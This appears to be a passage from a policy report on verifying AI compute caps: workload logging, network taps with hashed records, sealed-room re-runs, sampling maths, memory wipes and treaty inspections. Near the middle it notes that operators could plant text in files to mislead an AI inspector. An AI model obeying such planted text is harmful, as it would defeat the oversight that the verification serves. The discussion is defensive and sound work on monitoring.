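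An open design does not guarantee that the factory built what the drawings show. The parties could have one side supply the modules and the other choose some at random to take apart. If a fraction f of the modules differs from the design and inspectors can recognize every altered one, the chance that k dismantled modules include at least one is

g = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If one module in ten has been altered, inspectors who dismantle 30 have a 96% chance of finding at least one altered module. If one in a hundred has been altered, they need to dismantle about 300 for a similar chance. The method works well against large-scale tampering, but it could miss a few altered units and does not protect against a flaw in the shared design that both sides have overlooked.

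Joint control of the signing keys would keep either government from forging a report alone. A report would count only if it carried signatures from two keys, one held by each side. The parties could apply the same rule to firmware updates, but either side could then block an urgent security repair by withholding its signature.

Add-on modules could also allow verification to start sooner than waiting for new chips would, since technicians could in principle fit them to servers already in use. Each module would have to be placed where it can observe the chip's power or connections, in an enclosure that prevents the operator from routing data around it. Fitting modules to millions of existing chips would be a large project, and both governments would want to watch the installation.

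## Checking the record of what the chips ran

Share caps and run caps, unlike stock caps, limit what operators do with their chips, and a prohibited job could run on any chip at any hour. Site meters and chip telemetry cannot distinguish permitted from prohibited training, so the verifier also needs the operator's own records and a way to test them.

### An account of every chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip for one hour, whether the chip is busy or not. Over any period,

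chips × hours = declared workloads + idle time + unexplained remainder

with each term on the right in chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. Suppose the operator's log lists 30.6 million chip-hours of work and 2.4 million of idle time. The remaining 0.6 million is less than 2% of the total, but at half their peak speed the chips could perform about 10^24 FLOP in that time. That is the whole of the limit on a single run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

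A careful cheater would leave no chip time unaccounted for. The operator could record prohibited work as idle time, label it as something permitted, or overstate how long a permitted job took. False idle time is the easiest of these to catch, because a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. The verifier needs evidence about the jobs themselves to catch the other two.

### What a company would log and publish

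In November 2026, Lifland proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures", regular reports on how a company uses its compute, checked by an outside auditor. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see went to the stated uses, and that the company isn't using any other compute. The second check has to cover more than the company's own chips. A company could have a competitor's public model do its AI research, or could pass research through the service it provides to customers and bring the results back in.

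A week later, Larsen and Dean published a procedure. Under it, the company logs every job with the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time window and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also logs the code and datasets, a link to any AI agent that started the job, and links to any jobs and agents the job started. When a model answers requests, the company logs the model, the amount of text and whether the output is later used in training. It also keeps the conversation unless the customer's contract forbids this. Conversations it can't keep are harder to audit because the company has no text to show.

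The company then converts its chip-hours into H100-equivalents, and AI classifiers and human reviewers decide which jobs count as capabilities work. Customer traffic counts if the company trains on it. In the example of a company without a cap, counting that traffic raises the capabilities share from 64% to 66%.

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the results every two weeks. Each report would give the allocation, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had labeled as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute under that label went to capabilities work, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If the fraction were 2%, the chance would be about 45%. But the company writes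 the descriptions, so readers might not recognize a mislabeled project.

### What a 6% error would mean

Larsen and Dean think this basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong reason to get around it. Executives could lie, or employees could conspire without the executives' knowledge. The numbers could also be wrong without explicit deception, if staff under pressure to meet the target labeled doubtful projects in whichever way helped or moved work to outside compute.

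They argue that additional auditing measures could hold error to about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat. This figure is a forecast for a system that does not exist yet, and they say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% for capabilities work could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. Even then, the fall from 66% to 21% would be 88% of the intended fall to 15%. A regulator who wanted to be sure of keeping the true share under 15% could require a reported share of 9%, but honest companies would then lose two-fifths of their allowance. If the error is instead 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 15.9%, only slightly over the cap.

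The same error would be far too large for a run cap. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days, 260 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

### Network taps and a sealed room

An auditor with legal powers may be able to work from a log the company keeps on itself, but a rival government would want evidence that the company could not alter later. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to get such evidence. Firmware on the chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in memory, and the company would keep records of the training that produced that model. Inspectors could later choose some of the fingerprints and re-run parts of the training to check the records.

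Shavit's scheme depends on trustworthy firmware, which rival governments are unlikely to accept. More recent designs record network traffic instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for example, builds on the network taps described by Baker and colleagues and on similar ideas from Harack and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines taps with later re-runs and assumes that the two sides are hostile states with the world's best hackers.

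The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly work backward from the hash to the data, or find different data with the same hash. Once the verifier holds the hash, the operator cannot substitute a more innocent record. The system works as follows:

1. Guards, seals and enclosures ensure that data can enter and leave a group of servers only through monitored cables. For inference, a group (or pod) might contain a few hundred chips.
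2. A splitter made of fused glass fibers copies the light in each cable to the verifier's tap. The tap divides the traffic into chunks and calculates a hash of each one. Its circuits are fixed and it runs no software, which leaves very little to hack.
3. The tap sends the verifier the hashes and nothing else. A second splitter gives the operator the same stream, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that no secrets are leaking out.
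4. The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
5. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed room inside the data center. The room holds at least three small computer clusters. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the job and judges whether the agreement permits it.
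6. The clusters compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. If they find no problem, the result may be no more than a list of the hashes they checked.

Re-running a large model takes fast chips, which neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya's design therefore uses a small, simple device to control them. The device gives the chips the inputs but not the output the operator claimed, so a compromised chip cannot match that output without doing the calculation.

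An operator who cannot supply data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different output, the operator may have lied, or a machine may have malfunctioned. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate, and Cankaya does not specify a procedure.

### How many jobs to re-run

The formula for dismantled modules in the previous section applies to records too. If a fraction p of them is false and a re-run always exposes a false one, n random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Cankaya gives values for several sample sizes:

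| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | Largest false share that a clean result leaves open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so 3,000 checks are as informative for a million chips as for a thousand. But 0.1% of a million chips is 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 days, so the verifier has to keep sampling. With 3,000 checks a day, a prohibited job that accounted for 0.01% of the records would have a 26% chance of being found on the first day. If it ran on 100 H100s, it would need about 230 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the verifier would almost certainly find it before then.

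Because the samples are so small, the verifier can use checks that require a lot of computation. One option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation gave a stated result without revealing the private data used in it. Such proofs could replace the sealed room. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

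FlashProve's developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving a reply took about 72 times as much chip time as producing it, or 94 times at the heaviest load. Proving every request would therefore take far too much chip time, but proving a sample is practical. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or roughly 9,300 requests of 1,024 tokens a day, so a single chip could supply the 3,000 daily proofs with time to spare.

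A proof of this kind shows that a particular model gave a particular reply, but not that the chips did nothing else that day. The prototype could also contain errors, since Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the working code all match.

### Re-runs that do not match

Running the same model on the same question twice can give slightly different numbers. Chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a chip kept only three digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 would come to 1,000 when added from left to right, but to 1,010 if the chip added the two fours first. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divides the model among chips and how many requests the chip processes together. A tiny difference can change one word of a reply, and everything after that word may change too.

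Cankaya argues that an operator can solve this by recording those details. Most of them stay the same while a model is in service. Only the number of requests in each batch changes from moment to moment, so the operator needs to log just one whole number per batch. Cankaya's proof-of-concept emulator, which is not built for speed, reproduces the rounding exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters. Reproducing a chip's rounding inside a zero-knowledge proof remains an open problem, because the proofs work with whole numbers.

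Another method, DiFR, allows small numerical differences and tests statistically whether the declared model could have produced the output. This is easier for the operator, but any tolerance leaves some room to hide information in the output.

Even a few innocent mismatches could also cause trouble. If one honest record in a thousand failed its re-run, 3,000 checks would produce three failures every day. An operator who knew this could blame a real violation on a malfunction, and a verifier who treated every failure as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system first to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

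### Work that leaves no record

Sampling can expose a false record, but a hidden job may leave no record to check. A pod could process its declared requests correctly and train a model in its idle time without sending anything through the tap, and every re-run would still match the record.

The enclosure limits the size of a hidden run, because a large one would need to exchange results between pods. Cankaya thinks defenses could keep secret communication by radio, sound or power cable below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, the 200-gigabyte exchange from the previous section would take about 50 years. A single pod is still dangerous under a strict cap. With 300 H100s, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in 77 days if it did nothing else, or in just over a year using a fifth of its time.

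The re-runs can help here, because they show how much computing the declared jobs really need. If the jobs should have taken 80% of a pod's chip-hours and the log puts them at 100%, the operator has to explain the other 20%. The accuracy of this comparison is critical. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three conditions, at least one of which its author would want to see before being confident that checks on inference would slow training substantially:

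- proof of what the chips computed or held in memory that accounts for more than 95% of computation
- memory wipes every few minutes
- re-runs precise enough to cut the capacity for hidden messages in the outputs below 0.01%

The author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

A memory wipe fills a machine's entire memory with random data. The verifier then asks for random pieces of that data, and a machine that had kept a hidden model would not have room for all the data. Frequent wipes would keep destroying the progress of a secret run. The hardware engineering firm Amodo Design has experimented with wipes on H200s. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a full wipe of a GB200 server would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to write. Skipping the disks would cut this to about 43 minutes, but the disks could then hold a copy of the hidden model. Even one 43-minute wipe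 a day would make the server unavailable 3% of the time, and wipes every few minutes would be impossible at that speed.

### Disputes over what counts as capabilities research

Perfect records would not settle every dispute under a share cap. Suppose a company reports using 12% of its compute for capabilities work and uses another 5% for a project that makes models both more honest and more useful. The company complies if the project counts as safety research, but if it counts as capabilities work, the share rises to 17% and the company is in breach.

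Larsen and Dean's rule would count it as capabilities work. They say the exact boundary matters little so long as a company cannot use the other category for work that greatly improves capabilities. But a broad rule could discourage some safety work, because a safety project with useful side effects would compete with ordinary research for the same 15%. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want accounting standards to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks responsibly.

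The think tank IFP would instead name the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. A company that crossed it would face incentives to move resources to other uses. An auditor would probably find a short list easier to apply, but companies would have a reason to redesign their research to fall just outside it.

A simpler rule would be to allow inference and stop training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that *AI 2040* recommends verifying inference first and training later. Checking training is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue, as a share cap does. An inference-only rule would also fail to stop much of the research. Coding agents and many experiments use inference, which can look the same on a chip as serving customers. Lifland warns that if an agreement delays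 training runs but doesn't restrict this research, better algorithms will accumulate and cause a burst of progress once training resumes.

A person or an AI system therefore has to read the code and judge its purpose. In the sealed room, an AI inspector could do this without showing the code to the verifier. Cankaya cites one protocol in which the inspector may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The operator could plant text in the files to mislead the inspector, and nobody yet knows how well inspectors would resist this. However, the hashes reveal any later change to the records, so better inspectors can examine the same records years later, and a cheater has to fool them too.

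### How much of this exists

Most of the parts have precedents. The operator of the German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp network traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* reports that mid-range programmable circuits can hash traffic at the speed of the fastest links, but Cankaya knows of no commercial tap with the hashing built in. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* compares hashing on ordinary processors with hashing on specialized network cards. The design also needs a filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic. This filter exists as a reprogrammed switch but not yet in the fixed circuits that the design requires.

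Researchers are starting to put the parts together. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the firm is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR re-runs on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment there and publishes the results, including the failures. These tests should be more informative than the designers' own because the team controls the test plan.

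The sealed room and the monitoring of training are less developed. Arms-control researchers have built devices that examine a nuclear warhead and give inspectors only a yes-or-no answer, but these devices are far simpler than a cluster that re-runs language models. To monitor training, the verifier would have to enclose a whole cluster or tap the much faster links between its chips. Amodo is still studying whether passive splitters work at those speeds.

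The system's cost is also uncertain. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The cost estimate for the taps assumes that a pod's external traffic is at most a hundred times the traffic from users' requests and replies, but Cankaya lists the actual composition of that traffic as an open question.

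In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that workload verification tools are not ready to deploy. An agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Workload verification would allow the data centers to restart.

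## Facility inspections

A site meter is informative only if the verifier knows which chips it supplies, and chips missing from the register cannot send signed reports, so someone has to go into the building to check which chips are there. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that one party suspects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of verification methods says that inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes them as ready to use, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

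### A visit to a declared data center

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an inspection procedure for export controls that would also suit a compute cap. Before the visit, the operator sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), shipping records, and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would already have much of this information, because each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters and would have to update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the clusters' locations, chip types, quantities and available serial numbers.

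The length of notice before an inspection is a compromise, because a week gives operators time to arrange escorts and cover sensitive equipment but also lets a dishonest operator fill empty racks with borrowed chips.

The inspectors first check the staff's identities. They then compare the building with the floor plan. They look for rooms missing from the drawing, follow power and network cables to where they leave the hall, and check whether the cooling equipment fits the declared number of chips. Nuclear inspectors do the same at reactors and fuel plants, and call it design information verification.

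Next, they pick chips at random and compare the serial numbers with the register. Labels alone are weak evidence, as the alleged Supermicro smuggling scheme shows. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants had already shipped the real servers to China when the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025. They allegedly showed the auditors thousands of non-working replicas, and later put serial-number labels on some of these for a U.S. Commerce Department inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. They suggest using the label as a first screen and then having the switched-on chip sign a random number with its built-in key.

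Before leaving, the inspectors put seals on racks and doors and check the cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a door, though it doesn't keep anyone out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras, and 400 radiation and other sensors in place. Data centers would be harder to seal than a store of nuclear fuel because technicians keep opening the equipment. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace more than one a day, and each replacement would legitimately break a seal. Inspectors would have to match every broken seal to a repair log and camera footage.

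Inspectors also compare the operator's records with what they saw. An operator might claim to have scrapped missing chips, so the draft treaty counts broken chips as working until officials have certified their destruction. Inspectors may question staff as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already grants this right.

The final report lists the chips checked, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and the follow-up the inspectors recommend. Some discrepancies will be clerical errors. If an honest operator mistyped one serial number in a thousand, a check of 3,000 chips would find about three errors, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on how to resolve them.

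### What inspectors can learn without reading any data

Inspectors can learn a lot about a facility without using its computers. The number and model of the chips determine the site's maximum computing speed, the cabling shows how many chips can work together on one training run, and the spare power and cooling show how many more chips the operator could add. Inspectors can also check for tampering with the meters, network taps and enclosures that other kinds of monitoring depend on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspections to this check for tampering, and doing it only on randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters.

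Inspectors can't see what the chips are computing, because a rack training a model looks much like one answering users' requests. They can count chips to verify that a declared site complies with a stock cap. Under a run cap or a share cap, visits are mainly useful for protecting the equipment that supplies the other evidence.

### How many chips to check

Reading 100,000 serial numbers would take a long time, but a random sample is usually enough. Suppose that an operator declares N chips and d of them are missing. If inspectors check n of the N at random, each missing chip has a chance of n/N of falling into the sample, so the chance of overlooking all d is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the risk that the inspectors will accept, gives a version of the earlier formula for random visits to buildings:

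n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

The table uses N = 100,000 and b = 5%. The last column assumes H100s running at half their peak speed.

| Chips missing | Checks needed | Time for the missing chips to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 30 | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | about 300 | 23 days |
| 100 | about 2,950 | about 230 days |
| 10 | about 25,900 | more than six years |

The right sample size therefore depends on the cap. At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a verifier has to worry about 100 missing chips. At a limit of 10^27, a violator would need about 63,000 H100s for a year, and inspectors would notice that many empty slots without statistical sampling. If each check took five minutes, 300 checks would take one inspector about three working days, and 2,950 would take a team of six about a week.

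Many H100 servers hold eight chips, so inspectors can check eight at a time by opening one server. The benefit is limited because a cheater can remove whole servers. A thousand missing chips would then be 125 missing servers out of 12,500, and inspectors using the formula would still need to open about 300 servers.

The formula also assumes that inspectors always notice a missing chip when they check its slot. If they notice only half the time, they need twice as many checks. If they read only labels and the slots hold convincing dummies, they may never notice, however many slots they check. Improving each check can therefore help more than enlarging the sample.

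### Chips that move between visits

Inspectors should draw the sample of racks after they arrive, since an operator who knew it in advance could fill those racks and leave others empty. They also need a method the operator can trust, such as combining random numbers that each side wrote down in secret. Otherwise the operator could suspect them of choosing the racks that interest their intelligence service.

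An operator with several sites can also try to show inspectors the same chips twice. Suppose two sites declare 50,000 chips each, but the operator has diverted 1,000 chips from the first to a hidden site. Inspectors count the first site on Monday and the second on Friday. If the operator moves 1,000 chips from the second site to the first before Monday and returns them before Friday, both counts will match the declarations. A thousand chips fill only 125 eight-chip servers, which a few trucks could carry. Counting both sites on the same day prevents this. With dozens of sites, inspectors could freeze all transfers and count a few randomly chosen sites at once.

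The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union used a similar freeze. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after they had landed, and the host then had to stop moving missiles out of it. Scher and colleagues would require at least 14 days' notice and official approval for every transfer of AI chips, so an unannounced transfer would itself be a violation. If visits are too rare to catch such transfers, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends adding cameras and checks at the site's perimeter.

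Inspectors can also have chips sent to them. Avellar and Grunewald describe random return requests, in which an official picks serial numbers from a register and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. Staff there can examine each chip thoroughly, which makes dummies much less useful. Recalling 300 chips from a site with 100,000 would affect 0.3% of them, less than the share that breaks down in a typical year. However, a chip's arrival shows only that it was probably in the right country. The operator could have taken it from an undeclared building.

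Video inspections also save travel, but an operator might use AI to fake footage of a compliant hall. Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that sign their footage, with each camera in view of another, or a live tour in which the inspector gives staff unexpected instructions. They rate both methods below an in-person visit.

### Routine visits: missiles and nuclear material

The START treaties are the closest precedent for counting chips. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side declared the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other checked these declarations with satellites and visits. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The successor treaty, New START, allowed each side 18 visits a year until it expired in early 2026. Inspectors chose one missile at a base and counted its warheads, which the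 host could cover to conceal their design.

The IAEA does similar work on a much larger scale. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University essay by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Each state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then measure it, compare the result with the accounts and seal what they have checked.

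For decades, this system focused on sites that states had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that makes it politically much easier to inspect undeclared sites. Inspectors still have to know where to look, and the agency depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services.

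Baker found that the strongest verification systems have caught every known serious violation. These systems are IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol and the inspections under START I, New START and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. But there were at most a few such violations, too few to estimate a detection probability, and others may have gone undetected.

Building an inspection system takes time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that states agreed on the IAEA's model inspection agreement thirteen years after the agency was founded.

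### Permanent presence: Votkinsk and Utah

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles and used permanent monitoring to check that factories had stopped making them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from the outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which made the task at Votkinsk difficult. Inspectors could not enter the factory, but they could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

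Guards at a data center's gate could likewise check that no chips leave, without seeing the data hall. They would have to search people and bags as well as trucks, because a chip fits in a backpack while a missile needs a large vehicle. Gate checks would also miss the most important violation, a prohibited model, which doesn't have to pass through the gate to be useful, as a banned missile did. The model can leave over a network cable or stay in the building and run there.

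Permanent inspectors inside the hall could check seals daily and respond to an alarm within minutes. Scher and colleagues would start with continuous on-site verification at all declared clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, including physical access for inspectors, because they don't trust the security of current chips. They point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

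The number of sites makes this expensive. The world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, by the estimate cited earlier, though not all of them hold AI chips. Stationing two inspectors at each would require about 670 to 2,650 people, and stationing a team the size of the one at Votkinsk would require more than 10,000 even at the lower count. By comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about a hundred inspectors for the whole world.

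Inspectors could also be difficult to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This gap would be less of a problem for counting chips and checking seals, which a trained technician can do, than for judging whether a training run is permitted, which may require someone the companies would also like to hire.

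### Challenge inspections and why nobody has used one

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest challenge inspection provisions of any global treaty. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, and the host must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.

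No state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for improvised missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. The right to request one may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can tell how many.

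It is also hard to stay ready for inspections that nobody requests. Of the OPCW's 193 members, 51 had not named an entry point for inspectors by May 2025, and 20 had given incomplete visa information or none. Another 29 issued visas valid for only a year or less, although the treaty requires two. The OPCW also limits inspectors to seven years of service, so it loses experienced staff, and it has recently begun to rehire former inspectors.

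Syria shows what can go undetected in the meantime. It joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons program. By 2016, the OPCW appeared to have verified that the program had been eliminated, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. After the Assad government fell in late 2024, the new authorities let inspectors search more widely. OPCW (2026) reports that its staff have visited 20 locations since March 2025, and that Syria may have been obliged to declare at least two of them. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). A UN official had told the Security Council in March that more than a hundred other sites may have been involved in the old program (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). Inspectors can check declared stocks accurately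 even when the declaration leaves out part of the program.

### Challenge inspections in the draft AI treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues adapts the inspection procedure used for chemical weapons. Once the treaty's executive council approves a challenge inspection, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The search is essential because an operator could remove many servers in a day. Both the host and the party that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, so the draft provides for lists of acceptable people drawn up in advance.

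The council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and would have to act by consensus, so each could block any inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes blocking much harder, and its members have still never requested an inspection. A version of the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It requires only a majority, but a majority of two is also both votes. If one country vetoed an inspection, the other would have a new reason for suspicion and could still use its own intelligence services, but the veto would leave the suspicion unresolved.

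The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, a kind of quota that US and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on in 1963. Twenty visits are far too few for a random search of ordinary buildings, which could take thousands, but they could be enough if other evidence has narrowed the search. If each suspicion has a one in ten chance of being right, 20 visits have an 88% chance of finding at least one violation, compared with 18% if the chance is one in a hundred.

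### Verified shutdown

Under the draft treaty, if inspectors can't establish what the chips at a declared site are doing, the operator must switch them off. Inspectors or other approved methods then continually verify that the chips stay off.

Verifying a shutdown is much easier than verifying a workload. With its chips off, a 10 MW data center needs power for little more than lighting and security. Switching 100 chips back on would draw about 100 kW, which would stand out on a meter. Inspectors can also seal the circuit breakers, provided they have checked for batteries and generators that could bypass them. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting down a whole facility as the reliable last resort because the operator can cut power to every chip from a single point.

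The main drawback is that permitted work stops too. An operator serving millions of customers would lose that business until the verifier had better methods. Weak verification methods would therefore hurt honest operators as much as dishonest ones.

A shutdown is also easy to reverse. A government that expelled the inspectors could restart the site at once. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, 10,000 H100s would reach it in 2.3 days, leaving the other parties very little time to respond. Switched-off chips therefore still need cameras and regular counts.

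### Inspections triggered by anomalies

Andersson Sundén and colleagues wrote their essay after a research sprint in April 2026 in which participants analyzed 99 verification provisions from 33 arms control treaties. They propose a new international organization for AI with three layers of inspection:

- A global network continuously collects data on power grids, semiconductor exports and the use of cloud services, plus any telemetry that operators volunteer.
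- Inspectors visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when a state asks or the data show something unusual.
- Some anomalies in computing activity automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without any state having to make an accusation.

The automatic trigger addresses the main weakness of the chemical weapons treaty. A small country might never accuse a great power, but it could accept a rule that applies to everyone. Inspections would also carry less stigma if a statistical threshold often triggered them.

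The difficulty is setting the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues designed their day-long test for training rhythms to flag at most one compliant site in a thousand. Starting a new test each day at 300 sites could produce about 110 false alarms a year, more than five times the number of challenge inspections the draft treaty allows in one country. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more violations. Inspectors could also respond to an alarm by asking questions first, and travel only if a second kind of evidence supported it.

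Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to future work. An automatic rule also cannot force a country to admit inspectors. In 1993, intelligence about undeclared plutonium led the IAEA to demand a special inspection in North Korea, which refused.

### Managed access

Foreign inspectors might use their access to a data center to spy. *Verification for International AI Governance* treats this risk as the central political challenge for some agreements, because the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. Arms control partly addresses this problem through managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see but must still resolve their question about compliance.

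The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host of an inspection remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict some areas to individual inspectors. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the compliance concern another way. At a data center, the host could cover screens and any unusual cooling or network equipment, and lead the team along an agreed route. The inspectors would still choose the racks at random. Staff would open only those racks, and the inspectors would read the serial numbers and request a signed reply from each chip. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors who monitor training at a site from taking data or storage devices out of it.

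The composition of the team matters too. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) analyzes the Uppsala treaty data and finds that states inspect each other in 58 of 61 provisions from bilateral treaties. Multilateral treaties more often use an international body, and such bodies are responsible for nine of the thirteen provisions for challenge inspections. International inspectors tend to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other more often examine particular items in depth. A mixed team could do both, with neutral inspectors walking through the whole site and a specialist from the rival state examining only the sampled chips. This would limit what the specialist sees, but the rival government would have to trust the neutral inspectors about the rest of the site.

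### Military and commercial sites

Managed access works best when the sensitive details are separate from what inspectors need to count. In a data center they often overlap. A cover that hides a secret network design can also hide extra chips, and random sampling can't detect chips in the part of the hall that inspectors cannot enter. If 5% of a site with 100,000 chips were off limits, the 5,000 chips there could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than five days. Inspectors could meter the closed area's power and tap its network cables, but they would then be relying on the less certain methods described in earlier sections.

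The owner of a commercial site may not own the chips in it, and the customers who rent the chips may have contracts that forbid outsiders near their equipment. AI chips may also share a hall with computers the agreement doesn't cover. Scher and colleagues want countries to avoid such mixed sites, but concede that separating the equipment might be more trouble than monitoring it in place. An international team could also learn a company's network layout and mix of chips by walking through the hall, and covering the equipment would only partly prevent this.

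Military and intelligence sites are even harder to inspect, because their location and number of chips may be secret. The draft treaty allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties may see this as unfair. Limiting access would also give a violator a reason to put prohibited work in a military building. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors could then visit most chips without entering a base, though the armed forces will want some chips of their own.

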